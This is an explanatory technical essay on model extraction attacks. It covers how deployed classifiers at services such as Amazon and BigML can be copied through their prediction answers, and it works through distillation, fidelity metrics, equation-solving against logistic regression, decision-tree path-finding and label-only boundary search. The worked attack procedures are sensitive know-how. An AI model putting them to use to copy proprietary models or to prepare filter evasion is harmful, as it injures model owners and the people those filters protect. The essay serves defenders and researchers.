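# Model extraction attacks: how a deployed classifier can be copied through its answers, and how to protect it

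## What it means to exploit the weaknesses of a learned model

In a model extraction attack, the attacker sends inputs to somebody else's deployed machine-learning model, records the outputs, and uses them to build a second model that behaves like the first. The attacker doesn't need to break into the system or interfere with training. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that the attack worked on commercial services. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then copied them through the ordinary prediction interface. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

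The attack depends on properties that a model has because an algorithm learned it from data, so some background on learning comes first.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of an intrusion detection system, which labels each event on a computer network "normal" or "intrusion". An expert could write the rules for this by hand, but in supervised learning an algorithm chooses the function using a training set, a collection of inputs already labeled with their correct classes. The function has a fixed general shape with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts these parameters to fit the training set.

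The algorithm compares parameter settings using a loss function, which turns each prediction into a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training minimises the average loss over the training set. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which takes a small random batch of examples, computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats many times. But the owner wants a function regular enough to carry over to unseen inputs, and a low loss on the training set does not guarantee that. Barreno and colleagues give the extreme case of a lookup table, which stores the right class for every training example and is useless on anything new.

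A neural network computes its function in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a set of constants called biases, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The most common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

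$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The standard loss for such a classifier, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. Here it is 0.41 if the first class was correct and 2.41 if the third was.

A model can be trained on the probabilities that another model produced for the same input, instead of on correct labels supplied by people. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named this distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), and used it to transfer the abilities of a large model to a small one. They argued that the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative. A good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still many times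 more than its chance of being a carrot, and such ratios show how the model generalises. Because these probabilities are so small, Hinton and colleagues divide every logit by a "temperature" $T$ before applying the softmax. At $T = 4$ the three probabilities in the example above flatten to 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, so the lower-ranked classes have more influence on how the small model is trained.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20, it made 74. A further test removed every image of a 3 from the transfer data. The distilled network at first missed many 3s, but it recognised 98.6% of those in the test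 set after a single bias was adjusted. The adjustment was chosen to give the best test performance, so the figure somewhat overstates the network's accuracy. During the transfer, the network's only information about 3s came from the large network's scores on other digits.

### Model extraction and its neighbours

Hinton and colleagues had the right to use both of their models. Distillation and extraction can follow the same technical procedure, but Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) distinguish them by intent and authorisation in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute. They also note that many AI providers forbid distillation in their terms of service.

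Tramèr and colleagues define extraction as an attack in which someone with black-box access to a model tries to learn a copy that closely approximates or even matches it. Black-box access means that the attacker can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the parameters. The model under attack is the target model (many papers say "victim"), and the copy is also called a surrogate, substitute or student. A query is an input and the answer it returns, and the query budget is the number of queries that the attacker can afford or the service allows. An attacker may aim for accuracy, meaning a copy that is right as often as possible, or for fidelity, meaning a copy that gives the same answers as the target model, including its mistakes.

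*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of detail in a classifier's answers: the name of the winning class alone, the winning class with its score, the scores of the few highest-scoring classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. An attacker who receives only the class name has label-only access, while one who receives probabilities or logits has score access. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), extraction is possible whenever someone can query a model repeatedly and the responses are specific enough to support supervised learning. Nearly all useful classification services meet these conditions.

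Published definitions of extraction differ in which attacks they include. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) divides extraction into functionality stealing, which reproduces a model's predictions, and architecture stealing, which targets the network's design. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) includes attacks that read a device's physical emissions, whereas *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts these side-channel attacks, which rely on signals such as power use or timing, in a separate class. The narrower definition, extraction through the model's answers alone, is more useful to the owner of an online classifier, since an attacker can do it from anywhere with an ordinary account.

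Stealing the file that holds the weights is a different attack because it requires unauthorised access to a computer. The defences against it are those of ordinary computer security, which Kiribuchi and colleagues assume are in place. Even with all of those defences, an attacker can still copy the model through its answers.

Extraction also differs from attacks on the training data, although an attacker may mount both through the same interface. In membership inference, the attacker tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training set, which matters if, say, the set consists of patients with a rare disease. In data reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the content of training records. NIST classes these as attacks on data privacy and extraction as an attack on model privacy. Extraction can lead to attacks on the training data, because many of them work better for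 someone who can inspect the model's parameters, and a good copy gives the attacker parameters to inspect. A copy can also help an attacker evade a spam or fraud filter, because the attacker can test inputs on the copy first.

### Tampering with training and probing the result

The distinction between poisoning a model and extracting it goes back to the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues. Causative attacks, which include poisoning, alter training by influencing the training data. Exploratory attacks, which include extraction, discover information about the model without altering its training, for example by probing the finished model.

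*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), an expanded version of earlier work, illustrates causative and exploratory attacks with spam filters. In a causative attack on the filter SpamBayes, the attacker sends messages full of dictionary words. The filter's owner labels them as spam and trains on them, so the filter comes to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and begins to block legitimate mail. In an exploratory attack, the spammer cannot influence training and instead rewrites a message until it gets through. The paper uses the term "probing attacks" for cases where attackers can submit inputs of their choice and see the resulting labels, and it describes the classifier in these cases as an oracle, a source that supplies a label on request.

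Model extraction is exploratory in this sense, so cleaning the training data does nothing against it. Barreno and colleagues, for instance, propose rejecting any training example that makes the resulting classifier measurably worse. This is a sensible response to poisoning, but an extraction attack contributes no training examples to reject.

Model extraction fits poorly into the rest of their scheme, which also sorts attacks by two kinds of harm: hostile inputs that pass as harmless, and harmless inputs that the classifier blocks. Copying a model causes neither. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) survey more than 100 papers on model stealing and its prevention. They use a later scheme with a separate category for confidentiality, where extraction belongs. They also found papers that use "exploratory attack" as a synonym for model stealing, which can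 cause confusion because the term in its original sense also covers evasion.

### The properties that make copying possible

In the 2010 paper, exploratory attacks "exploit existing weaknesses", which are mostly misclassifications that an attacker can profit from. Extraction does not need misclassifications. An attacker could copy even a classifier that never made a mistake, and its answers would be better training material. This literature has no single agreed definition of "weakness in the learning procedure". For extraction, the phrase refers to a few properties that learned classifiers commonly have.

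An attacker can use a classifier's answers as training labels. Human experts normally label data, and in active learning the algorithm chooses which examples they label. Oliynyk and colleagues observe that in model stealing the target model takes the expert's place. How much the attacker gains from this is disputed. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that much of the reported success of extraction comes from data the attackers already had, so the literature drastically overestimates the attacks. If that is right, a classifier for everyday photographs would be easier to copy than one for rare medical scans, because suitable inputs are easier to collect.

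The mathematical form of the model is often known and may be simple. Logistic regression, a widely used method for two-class problems, gives an input $x$ with $d$ features the score $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x+\beta)})$, where $w$ holds one weight per feature and $\beta$ is a constant. An attacker who knows this has only $d + 1$ numbers to find. More generally, Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2006 that an attacker who doesn't know the type of decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the winning class changes) might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the learning algorithm could need only a few well-chosen probes. They advise owners to assume that the algorithm is common knowledge.

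Scores carry more information than labels. A label naming one of ten classes conveys at most about 3.3 bits, whereas ten probabilities with many decimal places convey far more and shift with small changes in the input even when the predicted class stays the same. Some services also return a counterfactual explanation, an altered version of the input that would have received a different decision. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a result by Otto and colleagues that one such explanation is enough to recover all the parameters of a linear classifier under common measures of distance.

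In a ReLU network, every logit is a linear function of the input as long as no neuron switches between zero and positive. At a critical point, an input where one neuron switches, the slope changes abruptly. For example, a neuron with one input, a weight of 2 and a bias of −6 outputs zero for inputs up to 3, and then its output rises with a slope of 2. Anyone who can locate this bend and measure the slope can calculate both the weight and the bias.

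Finally, owners often take a pretrained network that anyone can download and adapt it to their task, as Jagielski and colleagues note of many image classifiers and of language models such as BERT. An attacker who guesses which network the owner used can start from the same one.

### Why an owner cannot simply patch them

Most of the properties above are deliberate, unlike ordinary software flaws, which depart from what the programmer intended and can be patched. The answers work as labels because they are usually correct, which is what customers pay for. A restricted mathematical form lets a model generalise from a limited training set, which a lookup table could not do. Engineers adopted the ReLU because it made networks easier to train, and they start from public models to save data and computation. Scores are the easiest property to remove because a service can withhold them, but customers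 use them to decide which cases need a second look. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* also notes that extraction from labels alone remains possible with more queries.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, treats any defence as a randomised procedure that sometimes returns something other than the model's true answer. It shows mathematically that an attacker can easily break such a defence if it still answers correctly with probability at least $1/2 + c$ on every input, for some constant $c$ above zero. For example, if a two-class service gives the true label 60% of the time and draws fresh noise for each request, an attacker who asks the same question 101 times and takes the majority answer gets the true label in about 98% of cases. A service can make this harder by storing its false answers and repeating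 them, but then its honest customers also receive those false answers every time. Barreno and colleagues argued similarly in 2010 that randomisation leaves the information available to the attacker unchanged in principle and only makes it more laborious to collect.

Jagielski and colleagues prove, however, that some small networks are practically impossible to copy exactly, even with access to the logits. For inputs made of 8-bit pixels, copying their network with 30 neurons in its hidden layer would take on the order of $256^{10}$ queries, or about $10^{24}$. This is because the network outputs zero on all but a tiny fraction of possible inputs, which an attacker would have to find by blind search. Such a network is of little use as a classifier, and a copy that always returned zero would agree with it on almost every input.

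## Deciding what would count as a successful copy

The network that almost always returns zero shows that an agreement figure means little until the owner has decided what an attacker would want from a copy, written down what the service reveals in each answer, and chosen the inputs for comparing the two models.

### Goals and motives

Jagielski and colleagues define three goals for an attacker. Write $f$ for the target model and $\hat f$ for the copy, each of which returns one score per class. The hardest goal is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every input in the space $\mathcal{X}$ of possible inputs:

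$$\hat f(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

Fidelity requires agreement only on inputs from some chosen distribution $D_F$, and usually only on the winning class:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x \sim D_F}\left[\arg\max \hat f(x) = \arg\max f(x)\right]$$

The easiest goal is task accuracy. It leaves the target model out of the formula and compares the copy's answer with the correct class $y$, for labeled examples from the distribution $D_A$ of the task:

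$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D_A}\left[\arg\max \hat f(x) = y\right]$$

Nobody can check functional equivalence by trying every input, and the problem is computationally intractable in general even for someone who has both models' weights. Accuracy and fidelity are easy to estimate by running both models on a test set and counting the copy's correct answers and its agreements with the original. On 1,000 test inputs, a measured fidelity of 92% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two attacks may be due to chance.

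Measured fidelity can depend heavily on the distribution of test inputs. When Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier for small pictures of clothing, the copies matched it on about 93% of ordinary test images but only about 60% of uniformly random inputs. The lower figure matters if the attacker claims functional equivalence, but not if the copy will only serve ordinary customers. In *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) prefer uniformly sampled inputs for testing claims of functional equivalence, because ordinary test data may never reach some branches of a decision tree.

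The right measure of success depends on the attacker's motive. A thief wants to use or sell a model without paying to develop it and has no reason to reproduce its mistakes, so accuracy is the right measure. The other motive Jagielski and colleagues describe is reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare a later attack on the target model, such as evading a filter. Fidelity is the right measure here, because an input that gets past the copy is useful only if the target model makes the same mistake. For membership inference, a copy is more useful if it reproduces the target model's confidence as well as its class names.

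An attacker must also consider the price. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* estimates the costs for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Commercial labeling would cost up to about 2,400 dollars, and the photographs are practically free. An attack that sends 20 million artificial images to the target model therefore saves money only if each query costs less than 0.00012 dollars. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable photographs, and queries the model only with those, could pay up to 80 cents per query. But this attacker gets a weaker copy. Even with 10% of the training data, the copy in the paper's experiments reached 79.21% accuracy, against 95.54% for the target model.

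When attackers plan evasion, researchers often report transferability, the share of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to change a model's answer) built using the copy that fool the target model. This share depends heavily on how large an alteration the tester allows. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 papers that reported transferability and found maximum alterations ranging from 0.01 to 0.9, so the scores can't be used to rank the attacks.

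### Why the exact weights are out of reach

None of these goals requires the copy to have the same weights as the target model. An attacker who sees only answers could not recover those weights anyway, because many different sets of weights produce identical answers.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has an input weight of 2, a bias of −6 and an outgoing weight of 3. For an input of 5, it computes 2 × 5 − 6 = 4 and contributes 3 × 4 = 12 to the next layer. Multiplying the input weight and the bias by ten and dividing the outgoing weight by ten makes the neuron compute 40, but it still contributes 0.3 × 40 = 12. The contribution stays the same for every input and every positive scaling factor, so an attacker cannot tell the two versions apart by querying the model.

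The answers also don't reveal the order of the neurons within a layer, because the next layer adds up their contributions. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders. A neuron that never contributes to the output can't be detected from the answers. At best, an attacker can identify a family of networks that all compute the same function, and for most purposes any of them is as good as the original. An owner who compares a suspected copy with the original weight by weight could therefore miss a perfect copy.

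### When the more accurate copy is the less faithful one

Suppose that a two-class target model is right on 900 of 1,000 test inputs, and that two attackers each produce a copy.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 850 | 870 |
| Only the target model right | 50 | 30 |
| Only the copy right | 30 | 80 |
| Both models wrong | 70 | 20 |
| **Accuracy of the copy** | **88%** | **95%** |
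| **Fidelity of the copy** | **92%** | **89%** |

Copy A is right on 850 + 30 = 880 inputs and copy B on 870 + 80 = 950. For fidelity, shared mistakes count too. With only two classes, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so copy A agrees with the target model on 850 + 70 = 920 inputs and copy B on 870 + 20 = 890. (With more classes, both models can be wrong in different ways, so the tester has to compare the answers themselves.)

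A thief would choose copy B, which is more accurate than the target model. A spammer looking for messages that the target model misjudges would choose copy A, because it reproduces 70 of the target model's 100 mistakes, while copy B reproduces only 20. A copy that made no mistakes would have a fidelity of only 90%, because it would disagree with the target model on all 100 of those messages.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) report a real case of this kind in *Attackers Can Do Better*. Their target model, a CIFAR-10 classifier, was 93.61% accurate. A copy trained on its answers to 45,000 images was 96.67% accurate, with a fidelity of 93.50%. Both models were right on 92.15% of the test images, a figure Oliynyk et al. call joint accuracy. The copy therefore repeated 98.44% of the target's correct answers (92.15 / 93.61), but only 21.13% of its mistakes. The copy was probably more accurate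 than the target because it started from a network pretrained on a large public image collection, while the target was trained from scratch.

Accuracy and fidelity usually rise together. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SecurityNet*, attacked 389 public image classifiers and found a correlation of 0.991 between the two measures. But those classifiers came from five datasets of very different difficulty, and the copies ranged from poor to excellent. The correlation mostly reflects that range and doesn't help in choosing between two good copies of the same classifier. It also did not hold for some badly trained target models, where many copies had high fidelity but varied in accuracy, as expected of faithful copies of bad models.

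### What the service reveals

The levels of access that Jagielski and colleagues list are easiest to compare on a single input. Suppose an email classifier gives one email the logits from the earlier softmax example: 2 for "spam", 1 for "advertising" and 0 for "personal".

| Access | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Label only | spam |
| Label and score | spam, 0.67 |
| Top scores (here two) | spam 0.67, advertising 0.24 |
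| All scores | spam 0.67, advertising 0.24, personal 0.09 |
| Logits | spam 2, advertising 1, personal 0 |

Each answer contains at least as much information as the one above it. With three classes, an attacker who has the top two probabilities can work out the third by subtraction, but this would not work with 1,000 classes. Logits contain more information than probabilities. Adding 10 to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so probabilities reveal only the differences between logits. From the rounded probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gap between the "spam" and "advertising" logits as $\ln(0.67/0.24) = 1.03$, slightly more than the true gap of 1.

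Some services reveal still more by returning a detailed explanation with every prediction. Oksuz and colleagues object to the blanket term "black-box" because it covers both these services and those that return only a class name. One such explanation, the input gradient, shows how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each feature. For a linear model, a single input gradient reveals all the feature weights. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment on handwritten digits by Milli and colleagues, in which a copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries. Switching off the explanations does not fully solve the problem, since an attacker can approximate them by probing the model around an input.

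### What a fair test has to state

Published attack results often lack the details that an owner needs to interpret them. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker knew. They distinguished four kinds of data, three kinds of output, and whether the copy had the same architecture (the arrangement of layers) as the target model, which gives 24 combinations. A quarter of the combinations had no papers, and none had more than 11. In their view, only attacks within the same combination can be compared fairly.

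Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the same confusion in newer research on attacks against language models, in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* When they compared six attacks using the same models and query budget, the ranking still depended on the metric.

A single total for the query budget can mislead. An attack may have needed fewer queries than the researchers allowed, or the attacker may have spent extra queries on checking the copy, which Oliynyk and colleagues recommend including in the total. A curve of fidelity against the number of queries is more informative. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) takes this approach for logistic regression, giving the rate of disagreement (1 minus fidelity) at five budgets on one dataset under three conditions: labels for random inputs, labels for inputs chosen to be informative, and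 labels with a counterfactual explanation. The budget also needs a point of comparison, such as the size of the target model's training set. Most attacks in the review used at most one query per training example, while attacks that relied on artificial images and millions of queries used 100 or more per example.

The tester must also state where the attacker's inputs come from. They may come from the same source as the training data, from another collection on the same subject, or from an unrelated one, or the attacker may generate them. Zhang and colleagues first gave the attacker half of the target model's training images, then replaced these with photographs from a different collection. The average accuracy of the copies fell by 27.8% for classifiers of house numbers and by 41.7% for classifiers of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The usual terms for these sources are unreliable,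 since some attacks described as "data-free" use an image generator trained on real photographs.

The copy's accuracy also depends on the model the attacker starts from. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, an attacker with 1,000 queries to one target model got a copy with 79.35% accuracy by starting from a pretrained network, and 50.41% by training a smaller network from scratch. Yet 29 of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed do not mention how the copy's weights were initialised.

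Finally, the quality of the target model affects how closely a copy agrees with it. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested *ML-Doctor*, a tool that lets owners try several attacks on a model before deploying it, on 20 classifiers of their own. Copies of one type of network agreed with the original on 92.7% of clothing pictures but only 52.4% of images from STL10, a small set of varied photographs. The researchers attribute the difference to the complexity of the photographs. But the STL10 classifier had learned from only about 3,250 images and was right on just 52.4% of its test images, so a faithful copy would have had to reproduce its mistakes on nearly half of them.

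Zhang and colleagues criticise this reliance on weak, home-made target models. In well-known papers on attacks, the CIFAR-100 classifiers had an average accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 78.5% for the public ones in their own collection. They found that more accurate public models were harder to copy. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the target model's accuracy and the copy's was −0.693. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, by contrast, fidelity was highest for the most accurate of the three target models. Three models is a small sample, but the attacks in that study were stronger. Most of its copies started from pretrained networks, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave each copy a short, standard training run. The failure of a weak attack is therefore poor evidence that an accurate classifier is safe from stronger ones.

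### The result without any queries

A copy may have high fidelity, meaning that it often agrees with the original classifier, without having learned anything from it. If a fraud detector flags 2% of payments, a program that approves every payment will agree with it 98% of the time without ever querying it. The owner can detect this by measuring fidelity separately for payments the detector flags and payments it approves. The program would score 0% on the first group and 100% on the second.

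A more demanding baseline keeps the attacker's inputs and starting model the same, but replaces the target model's answers with labels from another source. The difference between the two results is what the attacker gained from the queries. Oksuz and colleagues apply the same principle to explanations by comparing an attacker who receives explanations with one who has the same knowledge and query budget but receives only predictions.

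Jagielski and colleagues included such a baseline when they attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Their attacker had about 130,000 images from ImageNet, a public collection of labeled images. A network trained on the public labels, with no queries, reached 82.95% fidelity by a lenient measure based on the five highest-ranked classes. The same network reached 84.18% when trained on the target model's answers instead. The queries therefore added 1.23 points, although 84.18% on its own would look like a serious theft.

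*Beyond Labeling Oracles* found that once the attacker had enough data resembling the target model's training data, copies were about equally accurate whether they learned from the target's probabilities, its class names or the true labels. Probabilities gave some advantage to attackers with little such data. These experiments do not show whether the same is true for reconnaissance, because true labels contain no information about the target model's mistakes.

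The baseline should use only labels that the attacker could realistically obtain. Labels for everyday photographs are cheap, so an attacker gains little by taking them from the target model. Labels for medical scans require specialists, whom an attacker may not have access to. The fair baseline for a scan classifier may then be a copy trained on very few labels, and the same attack would be a much larger improvement over it.

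Owners can measure a copy's success better than attackers can, because they have test data that reflects real use. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, one copy built with 1,000 artificial images scored 94.58% on the attacker's own held-out images but only 66.06% on the real test set. When the attacker used a more difficult collection of photographs, the copy scored lower on the attacker's images (64.30%) than on the real test set (71.32%). An attacker who saw only the lower score might discard a copy that performs better in real use.

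## Solving for the parameters of linear models and decision trees

Some models are simple enough that an attacker can calculate their parameters instead of training an approximation. If the attacker knows the model's mathematical form and receives precise scores, each answer gives an equation in the unknown parameters, and enough equations determine all of them.

### Three queries for three parameters

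Logistic regression computes the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x+\beta)})$, and an attacker can undo the exponential. The odds $p/(1-p)$ equal $e^{w \cdot x + \beta}$, so their logarithm is linear in the input:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The attacker chooses $x$ and the service returns $p$, so each query gives one linear equation in the $d$ weights and the bias, and $d+1$ queries are enough to solve for them.

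Suppose a model has two features, weights of 1 and −2, and a bias of 0.5. The attacker knows none of these numbers and sends three inputs.

| Input | Probability returned | $\ln(p/(1-p))$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $\beta = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.8176 | 1.5 | $w_1 + \beta = 1.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | $w_2 + \beta = -1.5$ |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -2$. With probabilities rounded to two decimals, the same arithmetic gives 1.03 and −2.01. The inputs must vary every feature independently. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would give no information about the second weight, but inputs chosen at random almost always work.

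Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions for six two-class datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same class as the originals on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The attacker can choose all the inputs in advance, so a single batch request is enough. The number of queries needed depends only on the number of features, not on how much data the model was trained on.

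### Several classes

A logistic regression for $c$ classes has a set of weights and a bias for each class, which makes $c(d+1)$ unknowns. Some of these models compute the class probabilities with the softmax function. Others, called one-vs-rest models, use a separate two-class model for each class and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Each answer gives $c$ probabilities, but every probability depends on the weights of all the classes, so the equations are no longer linear.

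Tramèr and colleagues solved for the parameters numerically. Their program starts with a guess, measures the mismatch between the probabilities it predicts and those the service returned, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. With a small penalty on large weights, the mismatch for a softmax model has a single lowest point, so the search cannot get stuck at a poor solution. One of their targets sorted census records into five classes and had 530 unknown parameters. With 530 queries and about three seconds of computing on a laptop, they produced a copy that matched the target on every input tested. With half as many queries, the copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of the test data.

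For softmax models there is an even cheaper route. Dividing one class's probability by another's cancels the shared denominator, and the logarithm of the ratio is linear again:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j) \cdot x + (\beta_i - \beta_j)$$

These differences fully determine the model's answers, so $d+1$ queries are enough for any number of classes if the probabilities are sufficiently precise. For the census model, that is 106 queries, so the published figure of 530 is an upper limit on the number needed.

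The numerical method also works on small neural networks, but the copy may not be exact, because the mismatch can have many low points and the search may settle in the wrong one. A network with 20 hidden neurons, trained on the same census data, had 2,225 unknowns. With 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of the test data.

An attacker who knows the model's form needs far fewer queries. When Tramèr and colleagues copied the 530-parameter softmax model with a general-purpose network of 1,000 hidden neurons, the copy reached only 99.5% agreement, even with ten times as many queries as the attack that used the right form. Keeping the model type secret is still weak protection, because an attacker can record one set of answers and try each likely form on it.

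The recovered parameters can also expose people in the training data. An earlier attack on a model that recognised 40 faces needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one person's face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues extracted the model first, with about 41,000 queries, and then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer.

### Following the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time. The input follows a branch after each test until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class and often a confidence value. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same answer, so the confidence does not vary smoothly with the input and equation solving fails.

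The path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues uses the confidence returned with each prediction to identify the leaf that an input reached. A leaf's confidence depends on the training examples that reached it, and with several decimal places it often differs from that of every other leaf. If the service returns "good risk, 0.87310" for two inputs, they probably reached the same leaf.

In the paper's example, a tree sorts items by size, from 0 to 100, and by color. The attacker sends a red item of size 50 and notes which leaf it reaches. Red items of size 0 and size 100 reach two other leaves, so the tree must split on size both below and above 50. By repeatedly halving the interval, the attacker finds the splits at 40 and 60. Locating each split to within 0.001 takes about 17 queries. The attacker then keeps the size at 50, changes the color, and finds that only red items reach the original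 leaf. This leaf therefore contains red items with a size above 40 and up to 60. Every other leaf found along the way becomes the starting point for another round, and the attack ends when no unexplored leaves remain.

Some services made this easier by accepting inputs with missing features. BigML's trees stopped at the first test that needed a missing feature and returned the class and confidence stored at that point. An attacker could send an empty input to get the answer at the top of the tree, then fill in one feature at a time to find the one tested there, since only that feature would change the answer. The attacker could then work down the tree layer by layer.

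Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions on eight trees that BigML's users had published. They ran the trees locally and gave the attack only what the service would return. The largest tree had 318 leaves, each with a different answer. The version using complete inputs copied it perfectly with 101,057 queries, and the version using incomplete inputs did so with 29,609.

The attack works less well when leaves share the same class and confidence, because the attacker misses a split if changing a feature moves the input to a different leaf with an identical answer. A tree that predicted how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers. With complete inputs, the copy agreed with it on 92.45% of the test data. Incomplete inputs raised this to 100%. On a spam filter with 219 leaves and 78 distinct answers, the complete-input attack reached 100% agreement on random inputs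 but only 87.20% on real emails.

Counterfactual explanations make leaf names unnecessary. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, start at the center of the input space and ask for the nearest input that would get a different class. In their example, the center is (0.5, 0.5) and the service returns (0.5, 0.4), which reveals a split on the second feature at 0.4. The attacker divides the space there and repeats the procedure in each part until every part contains only one class. In their experiments, copying single trees exactly took orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding.

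This attack also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Path-finding does not work on them because a combined vote does not identify a leaf in any one tree. But the attack is guaranteed to produce an exact copy only if the service returns the closest possible counterfactual and searches within whatever region the attacker specifies. The number of queries can also grow very quickly if the tree splits many features many times. Khouna and colleagues tested the attack on forests using only one dataset, of criminal defendants, where the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest.

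### The experiments on Amazon and BigML

The table lists the resources Tramèr and colleagues needed for each attack on their own models at Amazon and BigML. Every copy agreed with its original on all inputs tested.

| Service and model type | Training data | Queries | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Artificial points, 2 features | 278 | 28 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Iris flowers, 3 classes | 644 | 68 |
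| Amazon, logistic regression | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Census records, 2 classes | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML, decision tree | German loan applicants | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML, decision tree | Steak preferences | 4,013 | 2,088 |

The digit images have 64 pixels, so the 650 queries equal $10 \times (64+1)$. The first model had two features and should have needed three queries. It took 278 because Amazon, by default, sorted each numerical feature into ranges and gave every range its own weight. The attackers first had to find the edges of these ranges by varying one feature and noting where the probability jumped. Amazon also treated missing features as zero, so a query with a single feature filled in gave an equation with very few unknowns.

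At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the most expensive of its four models cost 15 cents to copy. BigML let owners set their own fees. A customer who expected to make more than 1,150 predictions with the loan model would have saved money by extracting it first. Waiting for the service to respond took up most of the attack time.

### What labels alone allow

Without scores, an attacker can still find where the classifier's answers change. Lowd and Meek described such an attack on linear classifiers in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), more than a decade before the experiments on Amazon. They were studying spammers, who want to get messages past a filter and don't need a full copy of it. But when the features are continuous numbers, their method recovers the whole decision boundary.

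Suppose the two-feature model from the worked example now returns only "positive" when $x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5$ is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The attacker has a positive input, (1, 0), and a negative input, (0, 1), and changes the first into the second one feature at a time. The intermediate input, (0, 0), is still positive. Raising the second feature to 1 makes the answer negative, so the second weight must be negative. A binary search between (0, 0) and (0, 1) then finds the boundary at (0, 0.25).

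Labels do not reveal the scale of the weights, so the attacker sets the second feature's weight to −1. Moving one unit past the boundary, from (0, 0.25) to (0, 1.25), then lowers the score by 1. The attacker raises the first feature until the label flips back, which happens at (2, 1.25). Raising the first feature by 2 therefore adds 1 to the score, so its weight is 0.5. The score is 0 at the boundary point (0, 0.25), so the bias is 0.25.

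These values are exactly half the true ones, so the copy returns the same label as the target model for every input, but its probabilities are wrong. For (0, 0), it returns a probability of 0.562 instead of 0.6225.

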